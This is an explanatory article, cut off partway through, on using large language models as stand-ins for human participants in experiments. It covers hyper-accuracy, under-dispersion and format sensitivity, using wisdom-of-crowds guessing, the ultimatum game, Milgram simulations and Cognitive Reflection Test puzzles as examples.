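# Hyper-accuracy and format sensitivity when language models stand in for human subjects in classic experiments

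## How a language model is used in place of human participants

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one word or word fragment at a time. Since about 2022, researchers in psychology, economics and political science have been giving these programs the questions and instructions they would otherwise give to people, and analyzing the replies as data about people. Each run of the model counts as a synthetic participant, whose answer stands in for that of one human subject. The practice has spread across the social sciences, but it has two recurring problems. Models answer factual and reasoning questions more accurately and more uniformly than people do, and their answers change with the layout of a question even when its content stays the same.

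Several groups proposed the idea at almost the same time. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 thousands of short self-descriptions based on real respondents to American political surveys, and compared its answers with those of the respondents. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed *Homo silicus*, a simulated agent that an economist can endow with money, information and preferences and then observe, much as theorists reason about the perfectly rational *Homo economicus*. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) introduced the "Turing Experiment", in which a model has to reproduce the behavior of a whole sample of study participants, rather than pass for one person as in Turing's original test.

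Researchers use simulated subjects mainly because they are cheap and fast. Horton and colleagues ran all their simulations in minutes for very little money. In 2025 Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects* described researchers who use simulated subjects to run pilot studies and to estimate how many people the real study will need. A model also keeps no memory between calls, so a researcher can show the same simulated person every version of a question, whereas a human subject would soon notice what the experimenter was varying.

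Researchers can use language models to simulate experiments that are too risky to run on people. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, an experimenter ordered subjects to give what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room, and the stress caused some subjects to have seizures. Of Milgram's 40 subjects, 26 continued to the last shock. When Aher and colleagues simulated the procedure with 100 subjects, 75 did. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) lists other proposed uses, including simulating elites, small minorities and people of the past, and running questionnaires that are too long for people to sit through. For many of these uses, there is little or no human data to check the simulation against.

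### The steps of a synthetic study

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Aher and colleagues wrote a short scenario in which a Mr. Wagner offers a Ms. Huang $4, and ended the text after "Ms. Huang decides to", so that the most likely next word was "accept" or "reject". Text prepared for a model to continue or answer is called a prompt. The model's training text almost certainly contained descriptions of famous experiments, which can influence its answers to prompts based on them. This problem is known as leakage, and researchers often write new materials to limit it. Aher and colleagues wrote 24 new sentences for a reading experiment and a new obedience scenario to use alongside Milgram's.

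The prompt must also specify a participant, at minimum by name. Aher and colleagues combined two titles with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, and ran the game with 10,000 pairs of names. The names alone affected the results. In the largest model they tried on the game, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time.

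A persona prompt describes the person the model is to answer as. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built each persona from 31 attributes of one real respondent to the European Social Survey, including country, age, feelings about household income and 21 personal values. After the description, they added one question, such as how worried the person is about climate change, with the permitted answers and an instruction to return one of them and nothing else. A digital twin is a model given one real person's earlier answers in its prompt and asked to predict that person's new ones.

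The researcher's program then sends the prompt many times, each time as a separate call, and a second program turns the replies into codes. Suchecki and Florès looked first for an exact match with a permitted answer, then for a match after removing a leading number, then for an unambiguous shortened answer. Their parser could read all but one of GPT-5-mini's 210,000 replies. Older models kept to the requested format less reliably. When Argyle and colleagues asked GPT-3 for four words, it occasionally returned long phrases, short essays or nothing. Aher and colleagues avoided the problem in the ultimatum game by reading the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" directly from the model. They reworded their prompts until the permitted words had nearly all the probability, and looked at the outcomes only afterward, to avoid tuning a prompt toward the result they hoped for.

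The last step is to compare the simulated responses with human data. In the ultimatum game, players simulated by the largest of five models almost always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted a dollar or nothing, as people do. Players simulated by the smallest models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

Researchers make choices at every step, so two careful teams could simulate the same study and get different data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of these choices: the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way the prompt presents the response scales.

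### Probabilities, temperature and training

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one after "Can you come", and changing "come" to "eat" reverses the two. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

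Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "accept" a probability of 80 percent and "reject" 20 percent, odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, and a temperature of 2 reduces them to their square root, 2 to 1.

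| Temperature | "accept" | "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |

Many synthetic studies use a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suchecki and Florès note that OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

A model's probabilities depend on its training. A base model is trained only to predict text, using a very large body of writing. GPT-3 was such a model in 2020, which is why Argyle and colleagues wrote their prompts as unfinished first-person statements for it to complete. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. People write example replies for it to imitate and rate the replies it produces. A second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first is trained further to produce replies that would score well. Newer systems get additional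 training that rewards correct solutions to problems and teaches step-by-step reasoning. Most synthetic studies now use post-trained models because they follow instructions about personas and answer formats, but post-training rewards a good answer to each question, while a group of human participants gives a mixture of good and bad answers.

### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred people

If 100 runs of the Huang prompt yield 80 acceptances, the 20 rejections come from random sampling, because every run uses the same prompt and the same probabilities. In a poll of 100 people, the rejections would reflect differences in income, patience, experience and mood. Running the prompt 10,000 times would estimate the model's acceptance probability more precisely, but it would not provide any more information about people.

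The model's probabilities might still match the proportions in the population. Horton and colleagues argue that a language model resembles a random number generator more than an estimator, so a model trained on millions of people reporting random numbers between 0 and 1 would return any number in that range about equally often, instead of answering 0.5 every time. That is a fair description of an ideal text predictor. But when Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested GPT-4o, a post-trained model, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, the numbers bunched around 0.55. Asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told to produce one answer 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, it produced the first every time.

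Raising the temperature does not fix this. On some of these tasks, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as the runner-up. Jang and colleagues calculate that recovering a 70/30 split from such odds would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2. Newer models vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, appeared only 11 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's distribution is much closer to an even draw, though still measurably uneven.

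Personas bring back some variety because each one changes the prompt, but answers from the same persona often vary very little. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a store may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, 100 times for each combination of political outlook and price. In about half the combinations, all 100 answers were identical. On American opinion questions, Jang and colleagues found that the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 percent of persona-question pairs. Suchecki and Florès described people by 31 attributes, which explained 19 percent of the variance in real people's answers. The other 81 percent came from everything the description omits. Repeating the question to GPT-5-mini with the same persona produced variation equal to only 12 percent of that remainder.

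Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, in a single call and without personas, to estimate how the public's answers would divide. Its error was less than half that of the pooled answers from 100 personas, so the model may have the information that is missing from the personas' answers.

### What a study needs, and how researchers measure it

How much this matters depends on what the study is for. An opinion poll may need only an average. For lopsided data, such as guesses at a quantity, researchers prefer the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. They describe the spread by the interquartile range, which is the difference between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. In 1907, Francis Galton reported 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median was 9 pounds from the true weight, and the interquartile range was 74 pounds.

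Other studies need the spread of answers, for instance to learn how divided a population is. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. GPT-4o's "random" numbers between 0 and 1 had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for numbers drawn evenly from that range. Synthetic answers that vary less than human answers to the same question are called under-dispersed.

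An experiment measures a treatment effect, the difference that a message or condition makes. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their common standard deviation. If one group averages 5.5 on a seven-point scale, the other averages 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. If the synthetic answers show the same half-point difference but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, d doubles to 1.0, so under-dispersion alone can make an effect look large.

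Language models have a mixed record of predicting treatment effects. In a test by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, reported by Stanford University, GPT-4's predictions for 476 experimental treatments correlated at 0.85 with the effects measured in people and were as accurate as human experts' forecasts. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also gave significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people, depending on the model, which makes a positive result from a simulation hard to interpret.

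Researchers can compare whole patterns of answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They average the human and synthetic distributions, measure how far each lies from that average (the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities), and take the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no answers. If people split evenly between yes and no and every synthetic participant says yes, the divergence is 0.31. Such gaps persist in recent models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a fast and a slow way of generating survey samples with GPT-5.4 and reports that both diverge meaningfully from the human samples.

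The most demanding use is to predict one person's answer. Suchecki and Florès compared synthetic answers with those of the real people the personas were based on, and found correlations of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. An ordinary regression, fitted to human answers using the same 31 attributes as the personas, reached 0.44.

### Hyper-accuracy and format sensitivity

Aher and colleagues call a systematic difference between simulated and real behavior a distortion. In the hyper-accuracy distortion, simulated people tend to give correct answers far more often than the real people they represent. Aher and colleagues saw this when most of their simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminum, and again when they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old thinking about a trip to the moon. The child in the story divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles an hour,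 gets 3,982 hours, and converts the result to 166 days.

Unlike the false answers that developers ordinarily try to remove, a hyper-accurate answer is correct. It misleads only as data, because the person the model represents would probably have gotten the question wrong. Making a model more truthful can therefore make it a worse stand-in for human participants, even as its score rises on a benchmark that counts correct answers.

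Format sensitivity is a change in a model's answers caused by the layout of the question or reply when the content stays the same. Layout includes the order of the options and the response format (a letter, a number, a rating or free text). Suppose simulated voters support a policy when "agree" is listed first and oppose it when "disagree" is listed first. There may be no correct answer to check either result against, and a researcher who tried only one order would report that result as public opinion. People also react to the order of options, so it is useful to compare the model's shift with the human one.

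Collecting more answers to the same prompt corrects neither hyper-accuracy nor format sensitivity. Random errors cancel out over many runs, but the prompt's format is the same each time, and a model that has learned the melting point of aluminum can give it in every run.

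## Guessing quantities: the wisdom-of-crowds experiment

Aluminum melts at 660 degrees Celsius. When Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues asked volunteers for the figure in a 2013 study, the median guess was 240. When Aher and colleagues asked 1,500 simulated people the same question, the newer models mostly answered 660. The term "hyper-accuracy distortion" comes from this result. This was the last of four classic experiments that Aher's team simulated, and the only one in which larger and newer models did not come closer to human behavior.

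### Why a crowd can be right

In Galton's ox-weighing contest, the median guess was close to the truth although individual guesses varied widely. Researchers call this effect the wisdom of crowds. For example, if three people guess that an adult human has 156, 196 and 236 bones, and the true number is 206, their guesses are off by 50, 10 and 30, or 30 on average. The mean of their guesses is 196, which is off by only 10, because the overestimate of 30 offsets half of the 60 by which the other two guesses fall short in total.

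In general, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the guesses minus their variance (the square of the standard deviation). In the example, that is 1,167 minus 1,067, or 100. If all three people had guessed 156, the variance would be zero and the mean would be as far off as each guess.

Averaging does not remove a mistake that people share, however many take part, so widely spread estimates can still have an inaccurate average. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than as mere spread.

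Moussaïd and colleagues put general-knowledge questions to 52 people, and Aher and colleagues reused five of the questions. The human median was within 8 percent of the truth on three of the five. The two failures were the melting point of aluminum and the length of a year on Mars, which is 687 Earth days. The median answer for Mars was 365, presumably because many people knew only the length of Earth's year and gave that.

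### The simulated crowd

A Turing Experiment produces a written record of a simulated study, which researchers can compare with what people did. Ideally the model has never seen data from the experiment, but researchers cannot guarantee this when a company trained the model.

For the crowd experiment, Aher and colleagues added the title Mx. to Mr. and Ms. and paired each title with the same 500 surnames, giving 1,500 participants. They asked the five questions from the human study and five of their own, about the melting point of gold, the speed of light, and the number of human ribs, piano keys and dog chromosomes. All ten questions have an agreed answer that does not change over time.

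The prompt is written as a record of the session. In one example, Ms. Huang may not consult outside sources, and the experimenters have told her to make her best guess if she is unsure. The question comes next, followed by an answer line that ends with an opening bracket. The model must complete the line with a whole number and a closing bracket.

The researchers added the rule about whole numbers after pilot runs in which the models often wrote full sentences instead of a figure that could be averaged. With the rule, 99 percent of replies from text-davinci-002, a large GPT-3 model, were valid, compared with 51 percent from the smallest model.

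The rule also leaves no room for "I don't know" or "somewhere around 500". *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which simulated readers of science news, suggests how much this can matter. People answered 35 percent of the questions correctly and said "I don't know" to 24 percent. A model that answered directly got 92 percent right and never abstained, and giving it a mixture of personas only lowered its score to 90 percent. After the researchers also limited the simulated readers' memory, adding an "I don't know" option cut correct answers from 78 to 53 percent. In the crowd experiment, though, the format cannot be the whole explanation, because a wrong whole number was also a valid answer.

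### Exact answers and identical answers

The table gives the median answer to six of the ten questions, with the interquartile range in parentheses. The figures come from the appendix to Aher and colleagues' paper. The davinci model is the base version of GPT-3, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are later, post-trained versions. An interquartile range of 0 means that at least half of the answers were identical.

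| Question | Truth | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in °F | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) | 212 (0) |
| Martian year, Earth days | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) |
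| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) |
| Chromosomes of a dog | 78 | not asked | 16 (38) | 38 (0) | 78 (0) |

For text-davinci-003, the median was exactly right and the interquartile range was 0 on all ten questions. The answers barely varied, even though the prompts used 1,500 different names and invited the participant to guess. Using new questions made no difference either. They prevent a model from repeating the original study's results from its training data, but it can still have learned the correct answers elsewhere, since facts like the melting point of gold are in any chemistry handbook.

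A researcher who trusted this simulation would conclude that people generally know the length of the Martian year, but at least half of the real participants guessed 365 days or less. The simulation also does not reproduce the human crowd's error, which may be the more interesting result for someone who studies collective judgment.

Uniformity and accuracy usually occur together in these data, but not on the question about dog chromosomes. The answers from text-davinci-002 were as uniform as those about aluminum, but at least half of them were 38, and the true number is 78. (A dog has 38 pairs of ordinary chromosomes plus two sex chromosomes, so the model may have given a count of pairs.) A much smaller model, text-curie-001, gave 6 as the number of human bones, with an interquartile range of 1. On the same question, text-davinci-002 had a median of exactly 206, which is correct, but an interquartile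 range of 180, as a wise crowd of real people would.

Uniformity alone can ruin a crowd experiment, because averaging adds nothing when every answer is 38. Checking only for suspiciously correct answers would miss this problem in the dog data, so researchers also have to compare the spread of answers with human data.

### Successive versions of GPT

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, since one of its aims is to make models truthful. They compared davinci with the versions that followed it, assuming each had gone through more post-training than the last. Davinci's median answer was exactly right on none of the ten questions, text-davinci-001's on six, text-davinci-002's on seven, and those of text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT on all ten. GPT-4's was exactly right on eight, but only because it rounded the speeds of sound and light to 340 and 300,000,000 meters per second.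 The number of questions with an interquartile range of 0 rose from none for davinci to four for text-davinci-001, seven for text-davinci-002, and ten for text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Of these models, only the base model gave widely spread answers to every question, but its answers did not match the human sample well. They were more spread out than people's on three of the five shared questions and less spread out on the other two. Its median answer for 100 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit was 100, while the human median was 200.

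This comparison fits the post-training explanation but doesn't rule out others. The models may also have differed in their base model and training text, and OpenAI had not released those details. The evidence is also limited to one company's models and ten questions in one prompt format. A cleaner test compares the same model before and after post-training, as later researchers have done on a much larger scale.

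The small models in the same experiment also show that post-training alone is not enough to produce hyper-accuracy. Three of them, text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001, carry the same version number as text-davinci-001, yet their median answers for the number of human bones were 10, 18 and 6. To be hyper-accurate, a model must have learned the fact and also have a strong tendency to state it, regardless of whom it is simulating.

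### Three experiments that replicated

The other three simulations reproduced the human findings, at least with text-davinci-002. In the ultimatum game, a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but the simulated players refused low offers, as people do. A pair of names with a high acceptance rate at one offer between $1 and $4 also tended to have a high rate at the others, with correlations above 0.9. Each pair behaved somewhat like a pair of people with stable habits. The simulated subjects showed no such individual differences when guessing the melting point of aluminum.

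The second experiment used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but easy to misread at first. One example is "While Rick drove the car that was red and dusty veered into a ditch". A comma after "drove" removes the difficulty. Aher and colleagues took 24 such sentences from earlier research, paired each with a version that included a comma, and asked whether the simulated person had called each version grammatical or ungrammatical. In all 24 pairs, text-davinci-002 gave "ungrammatical" a higher probability for the version without the comma. The difference also appeared in new sentences that the researchers wrote. The human figures are for how often readers kept a mistaken interpretation, not how often they called a sentence ungrammatical, so only the direction of the effect is comparable.

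The Milgram simulation was the most elaborate. At each of 30 shock levels, the model wrote what the participant did next, and further prompts classified the action as a shock, a refusal or the end of the experiment. After a refusal, a scripted experimenter urged the participant to continue, up to four times per level. Of the simulated participants, 75 percent obeyed to the last shock, compared with 65 percent of Milgram's, but with samples this small the difference could easily be chance. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early, 23 did so after the victim had begun pounding on the wall and stopped answering.

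Aher and colleagues also wrote an alternative scenario to limit leakage, in which the participant keeps a sleepy driver awake by briefly submerging her in water. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued after the victim had stopped responding. This version has no human data for comparison and shares the structure of Milgram's experiment, so the result only rules out that the model was repeating the original text word for word.

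These simulations may have succeeded partly because there was usually no fact to retrieve. No reference book gives Ms. Huang's reply to an offer of $2, and a model's training text includes people who accept unfair treatment as well as people who refuse it. For the melting point of aluminum, the text repeatedly gives 660°C and seldom includes wrong guesses, because people seldom publish them.

Garden-path sentences don't fit this explanation easily, because they do have a correct answer. All of them are grammatical, and the simulation succeeded because the model judged many of them wrongly, as people do. The difficulty comes from the sentence itself. A reader who takes the words in order is surprised by "veered", and a program that predicts text word by word may be misled in a similar way. The question about aluminum contains nothing comparable that would push a model toward 240.

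The experiments also differ in what counts as a replication. In the ultimatum game and the garden-path study, it was enough for the average response to move in the right direction with the size of the offer or the presence of a comma. In the crowd experiment, the spread of the answers also matters because it is part of the phenomenon being replicated.

Aher and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 only in the fourth experiment, because these models came out after the first three were finished. The contrast between the first three experiments and the fourth does not depend on the newer models, since text-davinci-002 was used in all four and its answers already showed no spread on seven of the ten questions. But the results don't show whether the newer models would have passed the first three.

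### Estimation tasks on newer models

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, found the same distortion in GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had planned to use questions common in crowd research, such as the dates of historical events and the ages of celebrities, but dropped them because the models recalled the answers or looked them up on the web and gave nearly the same reply each time. Asking a recent model to imitate a less knowledgeable person does not solve the problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5.4 got 97 percent of a school test right when playing pupils, compared with 69 percent for real pupils.

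Brenne and Meske replaced their questions with eight whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorized. Five asked for rough estimates, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York subway from scratch. The other three asked the models to predict a future figure for an unnamed company from its past figures. Each model answered each question 30 times, and the answers now varied. When Gemini estimated the number of units of blood donated per day, its individual answers were off by 17 percent on average, while the mean of its 30 answers was off by 1 percent.

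Averaging repeated answers did not always help. Claude was given Amazon's share prices from 2010 to 2023, without the company's name, and put the 2024 average at about $145, with a standard deviation of less than $7. The true figure was $184.63. Single answers were off by 22.55 percent on average, and so was their mean. That can happen only when all the errors are in the same direction, so averaging could not cancel them out.

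On the subway question, pooling answers from different models gave a median closer to the reference answer of $450 billion than any of the three models' own medians. The median was $500 billion in a pooled sample with ten answers from each model, compared with $900 billion for GPT-5, just over $1 trillion for Gemini and $278 billion for Claude.

Results are similar for estimates of physical quantities, which can also be compared with people's. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked how many marbles, M&Ms or quarters fit into containers such as a measuring cup, and counted the true numbers by hand. The median of a human crowd was off by an average of 57 percent of the true number. The median of 30 model answers was more accurate than that for Llama 3.1 70B (off by 49 percent), but less accurate for GPT-3.5 (64 percent) and GPT-4 (100 percent).

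The models' errors were also distributed differently from people's. When Chuang and colleagues took the mean instead of the median, the human error rose to 91 percent of the true number, while GPT-3.5's rose to almost 1,600 times the true number because a few of its answers were absurdly large. A model's answers can therefore vary without necessarily varying as people's do. These two studies asked the models for good estimates, not for what a particular person would say. They therefore show what happens to accuracy when there is nothing to look up, but not whether a simulated person would guess as a real one does.

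Stored answers can inflate accuracy on forecasting questions too. Douven collected probability estimates from 15 models on 254 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Some of the events happened before the models' training ended, so the outcomes may have been in the training text. On the main set of questions, the large commercial models had a 35.8 percent advantage over small ones. On questions settled after every model's training had ended, the advantage fell to 8.9 percent.

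Most synthetic studies use a single model for all their participants. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested how this affects a group. They showed three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 14 photographs of a jar holding between 38 and 589 plastic disks. The models first estimated the number alone and were typically off by a factor of about three. Then groups of three discussed the picture in short chat messages until they agreed.

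In groups of three different models, the agreed number was more accurate than the average of the members' first estimates, as earlier studies had found in people. In groups of three copies of one model, discussion did not improve accuracy, whichever model was used. Diversity was not the only thing that mattered, since Google's model alone was more accurate on this task than the mixed groups. But a researcher who simulates a human discussion with copies of one model would probably miss a benefit that real groups get.

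Giving agents personas might supply the missing diversity. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), agents playing Democrats and Republicans estimated politically charged quantities, saw their peers' average answer and revised their own. Agents that answered without step-by-step reasoning became more accurate, much as human groups do. The level of detail in the personas affected how closely the agents' partisan bias resembled that of humans.

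A test of newer models is less encouraging. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) turned classic human studies into 30 simulations in which agents act over several rounds and see only what is around them. They ran eight recent models, including GLM-5.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Luna. Each model first predicted the direction of the effect from a description of the study, then played all the participants. The score is the share of results in the human direction minus the share in the opposite direction, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the two were equally common. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.85 when predicting and 0.45 when simulating.

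The gap was widest for the seven tasks on networks, communication and collective intelligence, where the average score fell from 0.60 to 0.01. In behavioral economics, the field of the ultimatum game, it fell from 0.84 to 0.30. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical intervention that raises the share of people who think cooperation is worthwhile from 25 to 75 percent, where people cooperate only if they think so. A model may describe all this correctly, but if its agents always cooperate, the simulated effect is zero.

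Giving GLM-5.3 its own correct or incorrect prediction before the simulation did not raise its score significantly, and neither did doubling the number of agents. Rewording the instruction that assigned the agents their roles, while keeping its meaning roughly the same, moved the score anywhere from 0.22 to 0.59.

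## Numeracy puzzles and strategic games

Psychologists study reasoning with puzzles that, unlike a question about the melting point of aluminum, contain all the information needed to answer them. People still get them wrong, often in the same way. Economists use games for a similar purpose, because the best move depends on how far ahead the other players think. To stand in for people in these experiments, a model has to make the same mistakes about as often as people do.

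### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is 5 cents. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05. Subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 gives the tempting answer of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

This is the best-known item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. The test has two other items. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (Five minutes, not 100.) And if a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, when did it cover half the lake? (On day 47, not day 24.)

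Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, used 50 new versions of each of three types of problem, so that models could not simply repeat the published answers. They gave all 150 problems to ten OpenAI models, and gave each of 455 people one problem of each type. They called an answer intuitive if it was the wrong answer the problem invites.

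| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Text-davinci-003 was too accurate to stand in for people in the crowd experiment, but here it gave the intuitive wrong answer more often than people do. ChatGPT-4 never gave that answer. None of the models in the table came close to the human mix, in which both the right answer and the intuitive one are common.

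The smaller models mostly made other kinds of mistakes. GPT-1 answered "a lot" when asked how many days a colony of bats needs to half-fill a cave. Two small GPT-3 models got 15 percent of the problems right, but almost all of these were widget problems, where repeating the most frequent number in the question happens to give the correct answer.

Hagendorff and colleagues gave the models no personas and set the temperature to 0, so each model's percentages reflect how its answers varied across problems, not across simulated people. The study tested what the models do by default and didn't test how well they could imitate a person who falls for the trick.

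Model size probably doesn't explain why the mistakes disappeared with ChatGPT. According to the preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by training text-davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two are probably similar in size. One visible change was that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its working in 97 percent of its answers, while text-davinci-003 never did. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the prompt, text-davinci-003 began to write out its working too. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent, and its intuitive ones fell from 80 to 29 percent.

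Written reasoning cannot fully explain the ChatGPT models' accuracy. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer without any reasoning, ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by only 7 percentage points, and ChatGPT-3.5's did not change significantly. Hagendorff and colleagues suspect that the ChatGPT models' training data included many similar problems. Their test with solved examples in the prompt shows how quickly such exposure can raise accuracy. With two examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy on the widget problems rose from 2 to 92 percent. The model needed seven examples to reach 92 percent on the lily-pad problems and 30 to reach 78 percent on the bat-and-ball problems.

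Response format also matters here. In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave text-davinci-003 the same problems as multiple-choice questions. By their scoring, correct answers rose from 5.3 to 11.7 percent and intuitive answers fell from 86.7 to 72.7 percent. A researcher could therefore report that 5, 12 or 28 percent of simulated people solve these problems, depending on whether the prompt asked for a plain answer, a choice from a list or some algebra.

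The same pattern appeared in questions that require no arithmetic. One example is "Which famous artist designed the famous church, la Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?" The intuitive answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona. People noticed such false assumptions in 26 percent of cases, text-davinci-003 in 18 percent and ChatGPT-4 in 88 percent. The researchers counted a model's answer as intuitive only after checking separately that the model knew the relevant fact.

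Models often make different mistakes from people. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) reports that most of the wrong answers models gave to classic reasoning tasks did not come from a known human bias. GPT-3.5 had the highest share of answers with a human-like bias, at only 21.7 percent. A weaker model may therefore match people's score on a test without reproducing their reasoning.

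More recent results still depend on the prompt, even when accuracy is high. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and many look only for cards that could confirm it. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were significantly more accurate than the human control group in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

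### New numbers and new principles

All the lily-pad problems that Hagendorff and colleagues used can be solved by subtracting one unit from the total time. A model could learn this rule from examples without understanding exponential growth, and could still apply it when new wording prevents the model from recalling the answer.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, changed the numbers so that this recipe would fail. One of their problems asks when a virus had infected 1/27 of a city, if the number of people infected triples each day and the whole city is infected in 6 days. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the answer is three days earlier, on day 3. In a harder version, the number triples every three days and the whole city is infected in 36 days, so the answer is nine days earlier, on day 27. In the algebraic version, the number triples every 3X days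 and the whole city is infected in 6Y days, so the answer is 6Y − 9X.

The researchers tested GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4, and told them to think step by step. Average accuracy was 86.8 percent on the original problems, 68.5 percent with two new numbers, 53.1 percent with three, and 20.9 percent in algebraic form. More than 90 percent of the errors were in the method rather than the arithmetic.

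This fits the idea that the models had memorized a recipe, but the new problems also take more steps, so a model that calculated unreliably would lose accuracy on them too. People's accuracy hardly fell, but the participants were five researchers from the same laboratory, so the human comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

In a second experiment, which separates the two explanations better, Ma and colleagues kept most of the wording but changed the mathematics. The number of infected people now grows by the same amount each day instead of doubling, so the virus reaches half the city in half the time it needs to infect everyone. Average accuracy fell from 86.8 to 12.5 percent, although the new problem is easier. In most cases the models still treated the growth as exponential.

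In this version, the tempting wrong answer to the original problem is correct, and the human group did better. A researcher who used these models to predict how the change affects people would get the direction of the effect wrong.

In 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, changing the numbers did not significantly affect accuracy, so the model was not just repeating a recipe for doubling. But when the principle changed, it got only 10 percent right on average across the three types of problem, and 82.5 percent of its wrong answers were the answers to the original problems. Apparently it could calculate, but its choice of calculation depended on the problem's resemblance to a familiar one. Newer models may no longer make this mistake.

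Synthetic participants are too accurate whether they remember the answers or calculate them. The source of the accuracy matters more when choosing a remedy, because new numbers alone would not have made o1-preview's answers any less superhuman.

### Digits, commas and periods

A model that does arithmetic better than people can still lose much of its accuracy when the numbers are written differently. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 336 arithmetic problems and changed only how the numbers were written. Both numbers in the title are the same, but the second uses the Devanagari digits used for Hindi. The main comparison covered four large models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B.

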